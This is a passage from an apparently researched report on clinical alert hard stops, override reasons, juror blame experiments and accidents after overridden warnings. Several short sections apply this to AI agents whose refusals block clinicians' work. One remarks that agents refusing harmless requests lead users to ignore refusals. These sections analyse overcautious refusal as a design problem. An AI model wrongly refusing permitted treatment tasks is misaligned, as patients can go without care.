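### A near-hard stop for warfarin and co-trimoxazole

The same team tested a much stronger block on the interaction in the warfarin case. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial with nearly 2,000 resident doctors and nurse practitioners at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. When a clinician in the alert group ordered either drug for a patient on the other, the software would not process the order. The message described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need". Clinicians could get past the block by phoning the pharmacy, or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia,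 a lung infection that affects people with weak immune systems. In the control group, pharmacists phoned clinicians to warn them, as was usual practice.

Clinicians in the alert group did not repeat the order within ten minutes of the alert in 111 of 194 cases (57%), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group, where the alerts stayed hidden. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, though the groups still differed at the end.

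The ten-minute limit makes these percentages hard to interpret. A doctor who phoned the pharmacy, or tried again half an hour later, could count as having complied. Park and colleagues found many more overrides in Seoul by searching for repeat prescriptions over 48 hours. The limit may also have made the alert look more effective, because a pharmacist's call to a doctor in the control group could easily come more than ten minutes after the order. But the 194 alerts involved only 52 patients, so some of the 83 repeat orders were probably further attempts that met the same block. The percentages therefore don't show how many patients ended up taking both drugs.

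Each month the team looked for delays in treatment that the alert had caused. It found four:

- One patient waited three days for co-trimoxazole.
- A critically ill patient did not get the co-trimoxazole they needed to prevent an infection.
- Two patients waited for warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days.

The delays affected four of 52 patients. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board stopped the trial after six of its planned seven months. The board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to deny the control group the alert.

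The wording of the message may explain some of the delays. It included instructions for getting co-trimoxazole urgently, but its only instruction for clinicians who wanted warfarin was to stop the co-trimoxazole first. The critically ill patient's case is more worrying, because preventing infection was probably the one purpose clinicians could enter to pass the block without a phone call. They used that route for only seven alerts in the trial, possibly because hurried clinicians didn't notice it.

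Strom and Schinnar think it is unclear whether the harm outweighed the benefit. The ethics board was weighing four known delays against an unknown number of prevented bleeds, because nobody had checked how many patients bled after taking both drugs. The monitoring also counted only delays linked to the alert, so it could not show whether patients in the control group waited for treatment too.

### Hard stops on tests and paperwork

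Hard stops have caused less trouble where wrongly blocking an order does little harm. Procop (2014) reports that a hard stop blocked 11,790 unnecessary duplicate laboratory tests in two years and saved $183,586, or about $16 per test, with no reports of harm. A later comparison found that a hard stop prevented 92.3% of duplicate tests, compared with 42.6% for an alert that clinicians could bypass without giving a reason. Clinicians had to phone the laboratory and justify the test to get past the hard stop, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the call from the effect of the justification.

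The person who encounters a hard stop may also lack the authority to resolve it. Procop told Maguire, a medical journalist, that his organisation's regional hospitals used only soft stops, partly because some doctors there might give written orders to a clerk. He worried that a hard stop would leave clerks and nurses caught between the doctor and the software.

TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* summarises a Yale review of 32 articles. Hard stops did better than soft stops in three of the four studies that compared them. None compared the number of adverse events. Some clinicians worked around the blocks. In one study, they avoided a template for chemotherapy notes because it contained hard stops. In another, researchers suspected staff of entering false data to stay below the threshold for a block. Many doctors rushed through a mandatory pain assessment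 even when this left contradictory notes, which would mislead anyone who later reviewed the case.

The case for a hard stop depends heavily on how often the alert is right. In the Seoul sample, a hard stop on every alert would have obstructed about 23 justified overrides for each inappropriate one. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, by contrast, a hard stop on the red alerts that clinicians rejected outright would have obstructed one justified decision for every 12 unjustified ones.

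Even a narrowly targeted alert can be false when the record is incomplete. In *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, a pilot trial of alerts about errors in prescribing newer blood thinners, 16 of 243 alerts (6.6%) were false for this reason. A hard stop would have held up those prescriptions until someone corrected the record or let them through.

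### Written justifications for antibiotics

Asking for a written reason that others can read is less drastic than a hard stop, and it changed prescribing in a large trial. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* describes the trial and its follow-up. It involved 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles, and concerned antibiotics for colds, flu and acute bronchitis, which guidelines advise against. For 18 months, each practice had between none and all three of these interventions:

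- *Suggested alternatives*: the software offered treatments other than antibiotics.
- *Accountable justification*: the software prompted clinicians to type their reason for prescribing an antibiotic into the patient's record.
- *Peer comparison*: clinicians received emails comparing their prescribing rate with the lowest rates among their peers.

The table shows the share of these visits that ended with an antibiotic prescription.

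| Group | Start of trial | Month 18 | Extra fall compared with control (95% CI) | Start of follow-up | End of follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | – | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (−0.1 to 7.8) | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points (2.9 to 9.1) | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points (1.6 to 6.9) | 4.8% | 6.3% |

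Prescribing fell by 11 points even in the control group, whose clinicians received only some education about the guidelines. Without a control group, the whole 18-point fall would have appeared to result from the justifications, but only about 7 points can be attributed to them.

Most of the benefit disappeared once the prompts stopped. Over the next year, the gap between the justification group and the control group shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant. The effect of peer comparison, which Penda also used, faded less. The researchers suggest that clinicians quickly noticed when the prompts stopped, whereas the peer comparison emails may have made careful prescribing part of how they saw themselves. A deployer that relies on written justifications will probably need to keep asking for them.

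### What reason fields collect

Most override reasons do not resemble a written justification. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found 177 different reasons on the menus of ten US sites. One site offered three reasons and another offered 100, and some were unrelated to drug interactions. Three categories accounted for 78% of overrides: the clinician would monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk. By choosing many of the reasons, clinicians committed to a later step, such as a blood test, that they then had to order separately. By choosing others, they deferred to a colleague, who often could not see the reason.

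In Riyadh, doctors had to choose a reason from a menu after every override, but one option was "No Overridden Reason Selected". Alsaidan and colleagues found that doctors chose it for 37.7% of overrides. For another 43.3% they chose "Physician Approved Override", which only restates that a doctor overrode the alert. The software also invited them to type a reason, which they did for 0.3% of overrides. About two-thirds of what they typed was gibberish, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh", so about one override in a thousand had a readable typed reason.

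Some of the more specific reasons must also be wrong. Doctors chose "Physician Reviewed Drug Interaction" 329,606 times but overrode only 310,096 interaction alerts, so they gave that reason for at least 19,510 alerts about something else.

Pharmacists' reasons can be just as uninformative. At nine outpatient pharmacies in one US health system, 73 pharmacists overrode 93,010 alerts in the last three months of 2024. They gave "Clinician Reviewed", the first of four buttons, as the reason for 89.4% of these overrides. They added a comment to only 78 of the 6,923 overrides of severe or contraindicated drug interactions. They chose "Inaccurate Warning" 48 times, so a manager who relied on the buttons would conclude that the alerts were almost never wrong. Yet the software raised duplicate-drug alerts for prescriptions that had already expired.

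Voluntary comments are rare but more useful. Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness*, studied alerts that encouraged doctors to cut back diabetes drugs for patients aged 75 or over. Clinicians commented on only 764 of 66,634 alerts. In 308 comments they disagreed with the guideline, in 203 they complained that the alert didn't fit their workflow (for instance, because another clinician was responsible), and in 69 they cited the patient's wishes. These comments help explain why the alerts had no detectable effect on prescribing in a randomised trial, after a pilot found a 5.1-point improvement. The trial also included monthly peer-comparison emails, so peer comparison doesn't always work either.

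### Why a visible reason may work better than a menu

A clinician can easily click a prewritten reason on a menu, such as "Benefit outweighs risk", and few people will read it. A written justification requires the clinician to say something about this patient, and a colleague may see it. Writing a convincing reason for giving an antibiotic to someone with a cold is harder, and a clinician who can't think of one may decide not to prescribe.

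The accuracy of the prompts is perhaps the best alternative to visibility as an explanation for the antibiotic result. The prompts concerned illnesses that usually don't call for antibiotics, so a clinician who stopped to think would often find no good reason to prescribe. In Riyadh, by contrast, pharmacists judged 79.5% of a sample of 307 overrides appropriate. Doctors who usually have a good reason to override an alert will tend to do so, whoever reads their explanation.

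The effort of typing could also have deterred clinicians. The antibiotic trial could not separate the effect of effort from that of visibility, because it had no group whose typed reasons nobody else could see. The gibberish in Riyadh suggests that a text field does little by itself when people can type anything and expect nobody to read it.

A third possibility is that the prompt worked as a reminder of the guidelines. The suggested alternatives were also a kind of reminder and had no significant effect, but this is weak evidence against the idea because the confidence intervals for the two interventions overlap so much. The loss of the benefit after the trial doesn't show which explanation is right, because effort, visibility and reminders all end when the prompts do.

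Clinicians could also have changed the recorded diagnosis instead of the treatment. A doctor who records pneumonia rather than bronchitis can prescribe an antibiotic without the visit counting against them. The number of relevant visits rose from 14,753 before the trial to 16,959 during it, which makes large-scale relabelling less likely. But that total combines all groups, so some relabelling could still have occurred in the justification group.

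*Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (Gellad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial now under way that should help a little. The software uses machine learning to estimate each patient's risk of an opioid overdose. Primary care practices in a large US health system fall into three groups: usual care, a passive flag on high-risk patients, and the flag plus several prompts. Some prompts ask for a written justification when a clinician starts an opioid, orders a high dose or combines an opioid with a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative. The clinician can dismiss these prompts. Another prompt encourages clinicians to prescribe naloxone, which reverses an overdose.

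The researchers expect results by mid-2027. The main outcome is a combined score for safer prescribing, which the naloxone prompt could raise even if the written justifications have no effect. In planning the trial, the team assumed that the share of patients with naloxone would rise from 12% under usual care to 20.7% with the prompts, while the share without a high opioid dose would rise only from 90% to 92.7%. Separate results for high doses and drug combinations would therefore be better evidence of whether written justifications work.

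### Whether interaction alerts help patients

More compliance is useful only if it prevents harm, and trials of drug interaction alerts have not shown that it does. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies up to the end of 2024 that compared care with and without such alerts. It covers seven randomised trials and one prospective cohort study, with 43,413 patients in total.

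| Outcome | Odds ratio with alerts (95% CI) |
|---|---|
| Change in prescribing | 2.08 (1.01 to 4.27) |
| Harm from the targeted interactions | 0.86 (0.56 to 1.34) |
| Death | 1.94 (0.88 to 4.29) |

Alerts changed prescribing modestly, but any effect on harm was too small or too uncertain to detect. The confidence interval for the odds of harm ranges from a 44% reduction to a 34% increase. Deaths were rare in both groups (0.14% with alerts and 0.07% without), and the difference could be due to chance. One study found that patients in the alert group went home three hours earlier, a difference Holbrook and colleagues call minor and possibly irrelevant.

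Drug interaction alerts may be an unusually weak type. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reports that they improved prescribing in five of the ten studies that isolated their effect, compared with nine of 11 for alerts based on laboratory results. Many interaction alerts depend only on which two drugs appear in the record, whereas a laboratory result concerns the individual patient. Hospitals would probably gain more from improving the alerts than from making existing ones harder to override.

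### Levels of resistance for an AI agent

None of these trials tested an AI agent's refusals, but they suggest what a deployer could expect from each level. An agent that does the task and attaches a warning is giving a passive notice. An agent that asks "are you sure?" adds a click, which probably wouldn't protect anyone much. Anthropic's testers approved most of the harmful commands they saw, and requiring a response made no clear difference in the warfarin and painkiller trial.

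An agent could make better use of a reason than a menu does. If the doctor answers "will monitor", the agent could offer to order the blood test immediately. Wright and colleagues recommend that alerts let clinicians act on them this way. In the warfarin case, the test might have shown the danger before the bleed. But if the agent also decides which reasons are good enough, users will learn to type the ones it accepts. Having a person review a sample of the reasons would be safer.

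A hospital should copy the doctor's justification from the agent's own log into the patient's record, where colleagues can see it, because the log may reach the vendor and nobody on the ward. In the record, the justification might also become evidence in a lawsuit. The doctor should write it without the agent's help. A doctor could sign a fluent paragraph drafted by a language model with as little thought as a pharmacist gives to "Clinician Reviewed", and reviewers would find such an empty reason much harder to spot than "CCCC".

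An agent's refusal becomes a hard stop when the user has no other way to get the task done. The doctor in the warfarin case could type the order by hand, but a clerk passing on a doctor's instructions might not be able to. If the refusal is wrong, the patient goes without treatment until someone notices. Two of the delays in Philadelphia lasted three days, even though clinicians could phone a pharmacist.

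A deployer that makes some refusals final should therefore give users a person they can reach quickly, and alert that person if a refused task is still undone after a set time. It should also search for patients who missed treatment, as the Philadelphia team did every month, because those patients won't appear in any list of overrides.

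## Experiments on how jurors and the public assign blame

If a doctor overrides a correct warning and the injured patient sues, an American jury may have to decide whether the doctor was at fault. Researchers can learn little from real verdicts about how juries treat AI advice, because most malpractice cases settle out of the public record and the rest take years, as Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* points out. They therefore use *vignettes*, short written cases that participants read before judging the people involved. Every participant reads about the same patient and injury, but the researchers randomly vary what the AI advised and what the doctor did. If participants who read one version blame the doctor more, the difference must come from those details or from chance.

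In the medical experiments, participants usually judge whether the doctor met the *standard of care*, roughly the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent professional in the same position.

### A radiologist who missed a brain bleed

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by radiology researcher Michael Bernstein and colleagues. More than 1,300 participants judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan, and they were harsher if an AI system had found it. Bernstein says that missing an abnormality the AI found could be worse for the radiologist than missing it with no AI involved.

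Participants were also more lenient when they knew how often the AI made mistakes, according to Penn State. This makes sense because a case reaches a jury only when the AI was right and the patient was harmed, so jurors never hear about the flags that the radiologist correctly dismissed. An error rate gives them some idea of how many there were.

Which error rate jurors hear also matters. In the earlier example of 10,000 drug orders, the software classified 90% of orders correctly, but 84.5% of its alerts were wrong. The patient's lawyer could accurately quote the first figure, and the doctor's lawyer the second. A clinician who ignored a more accurate system, such as AI Consult, would have less to gain from disclosing its error rates.

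Bernstein's team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working makes a difference (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke. The treating doctor ordered a scan before giving t-PA, a drug that can worsen a brain bleed. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleed. The patient received the drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

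In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, knowing about the AI's flag. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI, saw the flag, and read it again. Participants sided with the patient in 106 of 142 cases (75%) after the single reading and 74 of 140 (53%) after the double reading, a difference of 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 11 to 33). The 53% is close to the share in the earlier experiment when no AI was involved, so the second reading seems to have removed the extra blame.

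The second reading did not help the patient because the radiologist reached the same wrong answer. Participants may have seen it as a sign of care, or they may have given the radiologist credit for forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. The experiment can't separate these explanations because both changed at once. A hospital could adopt double reading to protect itself in court without knowing whether it catches more bleeds.

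The doctor in the warfarin case also had two chances to reconsider, first when the agent refused and then when the alert appeared. Jurors might be less generous to that doctor, who dismissed the alert without rechecking anything.

### Doctors who accept or reject treatment advice

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested four versions of a medical case on a nationally representative sample of American adults. A woman with ovarian cancer needs chemotherapy, and the hospital's AI recommends either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either follows the advice or gives the other dose. The patient is harmed in every version, so the AI's advice is right in the versions where the doctor rejects it.

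Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. They included German doctors because German courts don't use lay juries to decide these cases and rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

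| AI advised | Doctor gave | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose | Unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose | Standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose | Unusual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| **Gain from having the AI's support** | | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
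| **Gain from giving the standard dose** | | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The last two rows come from comparing the averages above them. The first compares doctors who gave the same dose with and without the AI's support, and the second compares the two doses when the AI's support was the same. (The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07.)

Both papers conclude that people care about following the AI and about following standard care, but the balance varies. In 2020, Americans gave the AI's support nearly twice as much weight as the standard dose, while German adults gave the standard dose more weight. German doctors were the most lenient group overall. The evidence that they cared about standard care at all is weak, because the effect was not significant (p = 0.23).

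Tobia and colleagues predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would strengthen as AI became more common. Three years later, Tacconelli and colleagues found that it was only about a third as large among Americans. They count their result as a successful replication, and the pattern did hold, but the smaller effect is the better basis for estimating a doctor's legal risk. Attitudes to AI may have changed again since 2023.

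The worst-rated doctor in three of the four samples, and among the German adults by a small margin, rejected standard advice in favour of something unorthodox. The doctor in the warfarin case is in a similar position, because the agent refused on the basis of a well-known interaction. When an agent refuses for a well-established reason, overriding it usually means departing from standard care too, so the doctor loses the protection of having followed either one. If the agent refuses a standard treatment because of its own prediction about the patient, the doctor cannot follow both the agent and standard care. Here the 2023 American results show no clear difference between accepting the advice and rejecting it.

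### Whether defying the AI adds blame

The chemotherapy experiments had no condition without an AI, so they can't show whether rejecting correct advice adds blame or whether accepting advice protects a doctor who turns out to be wrong. The distinction matters to a doctor deciding whether to use an AI.

In *Physician evaluation following medical errors*, Pezzo and Pezzo (2006) gave 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates cases in which a doctor made a mistake. Participants found less fault with doctors who had followed a computerised decision aid, even when the doctors had done so against their own opinion. They blamed doctors who defied the aid about as much as doctors who had not used one. Bernstein's team, by contrast, found that defying the AI increased blame.

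A third study used a more realistic trial. *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2006), an early conference report, describes posting a DVD of a staged trial to 1,000 adults eligible for jury service and getting 655 usable replies. The case concerned possible appendicitis, and the decision aid was a score that rises with the patient's signs of the disease. The report found that defying a high score made a verdict against the doctor more likely. The journal article, *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2008), reports that using the aid had no effect on verdicts, and is the better guide because it is the final version. Jurors mainly considered whether the decision to operate suited the symptoms. Jurors who found the doctor liable, however, wanted a harsher punishment if the doctor had defied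 the aid.

The kind of evidence may explain part of the conflict. Jurors who hear a list of symptoms can form their own view of whether the doctor should have operated, so the score adds little. But they can't read a brain scan, so they can take an AI's flag as evidence both that the radiologist was warned and that the bleed was visible enough to detect. The second point would count against even a radiologist who had never seen the flag.

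These experiments did not test whether participants blamed the radiologist for overriding the AI or because the AI's result showed that the mistake was avoidable. A study could do so by adding a version in which the AI found the bleed but the radiologist never received the result. If participants blamed that radiologist just as much, they would be responding to evidence that the mistake was avoidable. A similar situation arose in practice at Penda Health, where the trial's design hid red alerts from a clinician whose patient later died.

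### Taking over from a machine that was right

Experiments on cars let participants blame the machine as well. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) described cars with two drivers. The main driver steers, and the second monitors the first and can take over. Either driver can be a person or a machine, and a pedestrian dies in every case.

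In the cases closest to a wrongful override, the main driver is on a safe course and the second driver swerves into the pedestrian. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' ratings of blame and causal responsibility averaged about 83 for the second driver and 19 for the main driver. Whether the second driver was a person or a machine made no reliable difference. This evidence suggests that a person who overrides a correct machine gets most of the blame because they made the mistake, and that people blame a machine in the same way when it wrongly overrides a person.

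The gap was much smaller in a version where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. The driver who chose the worse outcome scored about 12 points higher than the one who did not. Many medical overrides resemble this version more than the first, because both the drug and the alternative carry risks.

When both drivers made a mistake, with the main driver heading for the pedestrian and the second failing to intervene, participants blamed the person more than the machine. The person's blame rating was about 17 points higher in each of the first two studies, but only 2.6 points higher in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans who read a realistic news story. That sample read no cases of wrongful override, so all the evidence on those comes from people paid small amounts to take online surveys.

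An agent that refuses a dangerous request and then carries it out when the user insists has arguably made a mistake too. The car experiments suggest that the user would still get somewhat more of the blame, which would benefit the developer. Awad and Levine have a similar worry about cars, that juries that are lenient with manufacturers give them less reason to improve their designs. But the experiments did not include a car that warned the driver first, and a warning could shift more of the blame to the person.

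### From a questionnaire to a courtroom

Participants in most of these experiments read a page or two online and answered alone. Real jurors sit through a trial, hear opposing experts, receive instructions from a judge and argue with each other. The stroke experiment included a short statement of the radiologist's duty of care, but a judge's instructions would be much fuller. At trial, an expert for the radiologist could also explain why the bleed was hard to see, or how often the AI raises false alarms.

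Deliberation could change the results in either direction. At the rates in the stroke experiment, about nine jurors out of 12 would initially side with the patient after a single reading, and about six after a double reading. The single-reading jury would probably find for the patient, while the double-reading jury could find for either side, depending on which jurors argued best.

The researchers also excluded many participants. Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of the people who finished their survey, nearly all for failing questions about the case. This left fewer people in the groups that read about a rejection (595) than in those that read about an acceptance (761), although the results held when the researchers included everyone. Tacconelli and colleagues kept 1,202 of 2,291 Americans. Some jurors will misunderstand what the AI recommended, and courts don't screen them out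 in this way.

Most disputes never reach a jury. A judge may end a case early if the doctor clearly followed standard care, even if jurors would have preferred the AI's advice. Settlements still depend partly on what each side expects a jury to do, so the experiments can matter there too. The experiments are more useful for showing which facts a lawyer would emphasise than for predicting the chance of losing.

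All the main comparisons also start after someone has been harmed. A doctor's overall legal risk depends both on how often each choice causes harm and on how jurors react to it. Suppose overriding a mistaken refusal would harm 8 of every 1,000 patients and obeying it would harm 40. If every injured patient sued, and jurors found against 75% of the doctors who overrode and 50% of those who obeyed, there would be 6 adverse verdicts for overriding and 20 for obeying, so a doctor who overrode would be less likely to face an adverse verdict even though jurors judged each injury more harshly.

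Grayson Baird, a radiology researcher, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive to agree with the AI because disagreeing will count against them if they are wrong, and that this leads to unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients. An injury from not giving a drug may also be harder to trace to a decision, so fewer patients would sue over it.

### Refusals and written reasons

None of these experiments included an AI that refused to act. Jurors might see a refusal as a stronger warning than a flag on a scan, and they might think worse of someone who did by hand what the AI had refused to do. But jurors who have used chatbots that refuse harmless requests might give a refusal less weight.

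The experiments did not vary the doctor's explanation either. A written reason could help the doctor by showing that they had thought about the patient, or hurt by proving that they knew of the danger. The effect probably depends on what the reason says. "Patient stopped warfarin last week" gives jurors grounds to excuse the override. "Will monitor" is a promise they can check, and the doctor in the warfarin case broke it. If written reasons tend to hurt doctors in court, doctors will learn to write as little as possible, and hospitals will lose the information that makes overrides worth reviewing.

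Participants in the medical experiments also judged only the doctor, so the results can't show how much of the blame jurors would assign to a hospital that chose a soft stop, or to a developer whose agent had refused so many harmless requests that the doctor started ignoring its refusals.

Researchers could study the first two questions with existing methods. They could use the warfarin case and vary whether the software stayed silent, raised an alert or refused, and whether the doctor gave no reason, picked "will monitor" or typed a reason specific to the patient. Detecting a drop from 75% to 60% in the share who side with the patient would take about 150 people for each of the nine versions, or 1,350 in all, which is about the size of the 2025 radiology experiment.

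## Accidents after a person overrode a machine's warning or stop

Participants in the blame experiments mostly judged one person's decision. After a real accident, employers, regulators and prosecutors can also look at the people who designed the equipment, wrote the rules or set the staffing. Two hospital accidents, one railway accident and one aviation accident show how differently they can divide the blame.

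All four machines followed fixed rules and could not weigh up a situation as a language model can. No one appears to have published a comparable investigation of an AI agent's refusal. The two deaths at Penda's clinics don't count as comparable cases because neither was confirmed to involve an override.

### The drug cabinet at Vanderbilt

On 26 December 2017, a doctor at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville ordered the sedative Versed for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was anxious about a scan. A nurse, RaDonda Vaught, went to get it from an electronic cabinet. These cabinets normally release only drugs a pharmacist has approved for the patient, but an override function for emergencies gives access to a much longer list.

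Vaught typed "VE" for Versed, not realising that she needed the drug's generic name, midazolam, according to KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death*. When it did not come up, she triggered the override and typed "VE" again. This time the cabinet offered vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those needed for breathing. Vaught injected it and left. Half an hour after she took the vial from the cabinet, staff called for emergency help because Murphey had no pulse. She died early the next morning.

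The cabinet's initial block on Versed was wrong, and it did not reflect a judgement about the drug. A pharmacist had approved Versed ten minutes earlier, so the cabinet would have released it under its generic name. But the same restriction correctly blocked vecuronium, because nobody had ordered it for Murphey. When Vaught overrode the restriction to get Versed, she also removed the safeguard against withdrawing vecuronium.

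Vaught then missed several warnings. The screen displayed a notice that overrides were for urgent orders, and the vial's cap carried the words "paralyzing agent". Vecuronium, unlike Versed, is a powder that has to be mixed with liquid. Vaught read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial without rechecking the name on the front. At the time, she was talking to a new nurse she was training.

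It is disputed how unusual the override was. The hospital's medication safety officer testified that there had been technical problems with the cabinets (University of Florida, 2022), and Vaught told the state nursing board that nurses there used overrides every day. If overrides were that common, using one is weak evidence of recklessness, and her failure to read the label is much stronger evidence of carelessness.

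Vanderbilt dismissed Vaught about a week after the death. Nashville Medical News' *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan* quotes the hospital's later statement that "a staff member had bypassed multiple safety mechanisms". The hospital had not reported the death to the state health department as the law required, according to the inspection report described in Becker’s Hospital Review's *CMS threatens to terminate Vanderbilt’s Medicare contract after fatal medication error*. Federal officials threatened to stop its payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, but dropped the threat when the hospital submitted an acceptable plan of correction.

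Prosecutors charged only Vaught, although an investigator testified that the hospital bore a "heavy" responsibility. They based the charge of reckless homicide partly on the override. In March 2022 a jury acquitted her of that charge but convicted her of negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, as Patient Safety Solutions reports. A judge gave her three years' probation. She had already lost her nursing licence.

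The hospital took vecuronium off the override list but left rocuronium, another paralysing drug, on it. Doctors need such a drug within moments when they insert a breathing tube in an emergency, and the hospital judged delay the greater risk. It also planned to extend bar-code scanners to the radiology department, where Vaught had given the injection without one. A scanner checks the drug against the patient's order, so it could have caught the mistake without slowing access to the cabinet.

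The patient-safety organisation ECRI argues in *Avoiding the blame game in preventing medical errors* that prosecuting nurses for mistakes will lead them to hide errors. Vaught's case makes this fear reasonable, because she told the medical team what she had done as soon as a colleague noticed the vial, and a nurse who has followed her trial might hesitate to do the same.

### The antibiotic overdose in San Francisco

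In July 2013, a 16-year-old at the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco, received 38½ tablets of the antibiotic co-trimoxazole instead of one. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the university, reconstructs the mistake in his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015). The prescribing doctor entered 160, meaning milligrams, but the screen was set to milligrams per kilogram, so the software multiplied the dose by the boy's weight of nearly 39 kg.

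The software then correctly warned that the dose was too high. The doctor and a pharmacist both clicked past the alert. It looked much like an alert for a dose only slightly too high, and the hospital's pharmacists were seeing alerts on nearly half of all orders. A robot packed the tablets. The nurse thought the number of tablets was odd, but her bar-code scanner confirmed that they matched the order, and she gave them to the boy. He had a seizure but survived.

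Two machines gave conflicting signals here, and the staff followed the wrong one. The dose alert compared the order with a safe range, while the scanner checked that the tablets matched the order, which was already wrong. Relying on a machine's approval can do as much damage as ignoring a warning if users don't know what the machine has checked. The same could happen if a hospital's AI agent refused a dose and a simpler program then approved it.

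Wachter interviewed the staff involved and treats the overdose as a failure of the whole system. His account describes no prosecution. The hospital later reviewed its alerts and removed some of the least useful ones.

### The brake demand at Wootton Bassett

On British trains, the Automatic Warning System (AWS) sounds a horn before caution signals and some speed restrictions, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't press a button in time. The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) applies the brakes if a train passes a red signal or approaches one too fast.

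On 7 March 2015 the crew of a steam train from Bristol disabled both. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) worked out the sequence from the train's data recorder and interviews, and set it out in RAIB's *Signal passed at danger on approach to Wootton Bassett Junction, Wiltshire* (2016):

1. At 59 mph, the train received a warning of a temporary 85 mph speed limit. The driver was leaning out of the side window because he could not see well through the windscreen. He took 4.1 seconds to respond, and AWS allowed 2.7, so the brakes came on.
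2. The rules required him to stop and call the signaller. Instead he indicated the problem to the fireman, who opened a valve that cut the safety equipment off from the brakes.
3. Before the brakes had released, the horn sounded again, this time for a yellow signal. The driver pressed the button within half a second, but thought the warning was about the speed limit and never saw the signal.
4. About 350 metres before the next signal, which was red, TPWS detected that the train was going too fast and demanded the brakes. The valve was still open, so nothing happened.
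5. The driver saw the red signal and braked, but the train stopped 550 metres beyond it, across a busy junction. Another passenger train had gone through the junction 44 seconds before the steam train passed the signal.

Nobody was hurt. With TPWS working, the steam train would still have run about 420 metres past the signal, but it would have stopped clear of the other train's path.

AWS correctly applied the brakes under its own rule, since the driver had not responded to its warning. But the danger it had warned of did not exist, because the steam train was restricted to 75 mph and could not lawfully have reached the 85 mph limit, so the crew had some reason to see the stop as a nuisance. The later TPWS brake demand was plainly correct, but it failed because of what the crew had done in response to the AWS stop.

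Neither man fully understood that the valve would also disable TPWS, so they overrode much more than they had decided to. A user who tells a coding agent to stop asking permission runs a similar risk. An override would be safer if it covered one action and then expired.

#### How the bypass became normal

Other crews had used the valve this way before. Witnesses' estimates of how often this happened ranged from almost every journey to two or three times in several years. The company, West Coast Railways, had recorder data for only three other days on the main line, and RAIB found that crews had bypassed the brakes on two of them. Three days are too few to calculate a rate, but the findings suggest that the incident was not just one driver's lapse.

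Several things had made the bypass attractive and easy:

- The horn produced 90 to 95 decibels in a cab where the noise could reach 91, so drivers missed warnings and the brakes came on fairly often.
- A stopped steam train takes a long time to get moving again and delays the trains behind it.
- The valve was within the fireman's reach, and its seal, which should have shown whether anyone had opened it, was often missing.
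- The company had stopped sending an inspector on every steam journey.
- It didn't routinely check the recorders, and the channel that should have logged the valve had been broken for more than ten months.

The first of these resembles the problem with drug alerts. A badly designed warning caused stops that crews found pointless, so they got into the habit of overriding stops, including useful ones. Better discipline alone would not have made the horn easier to hear.

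#### Punishment and repeat

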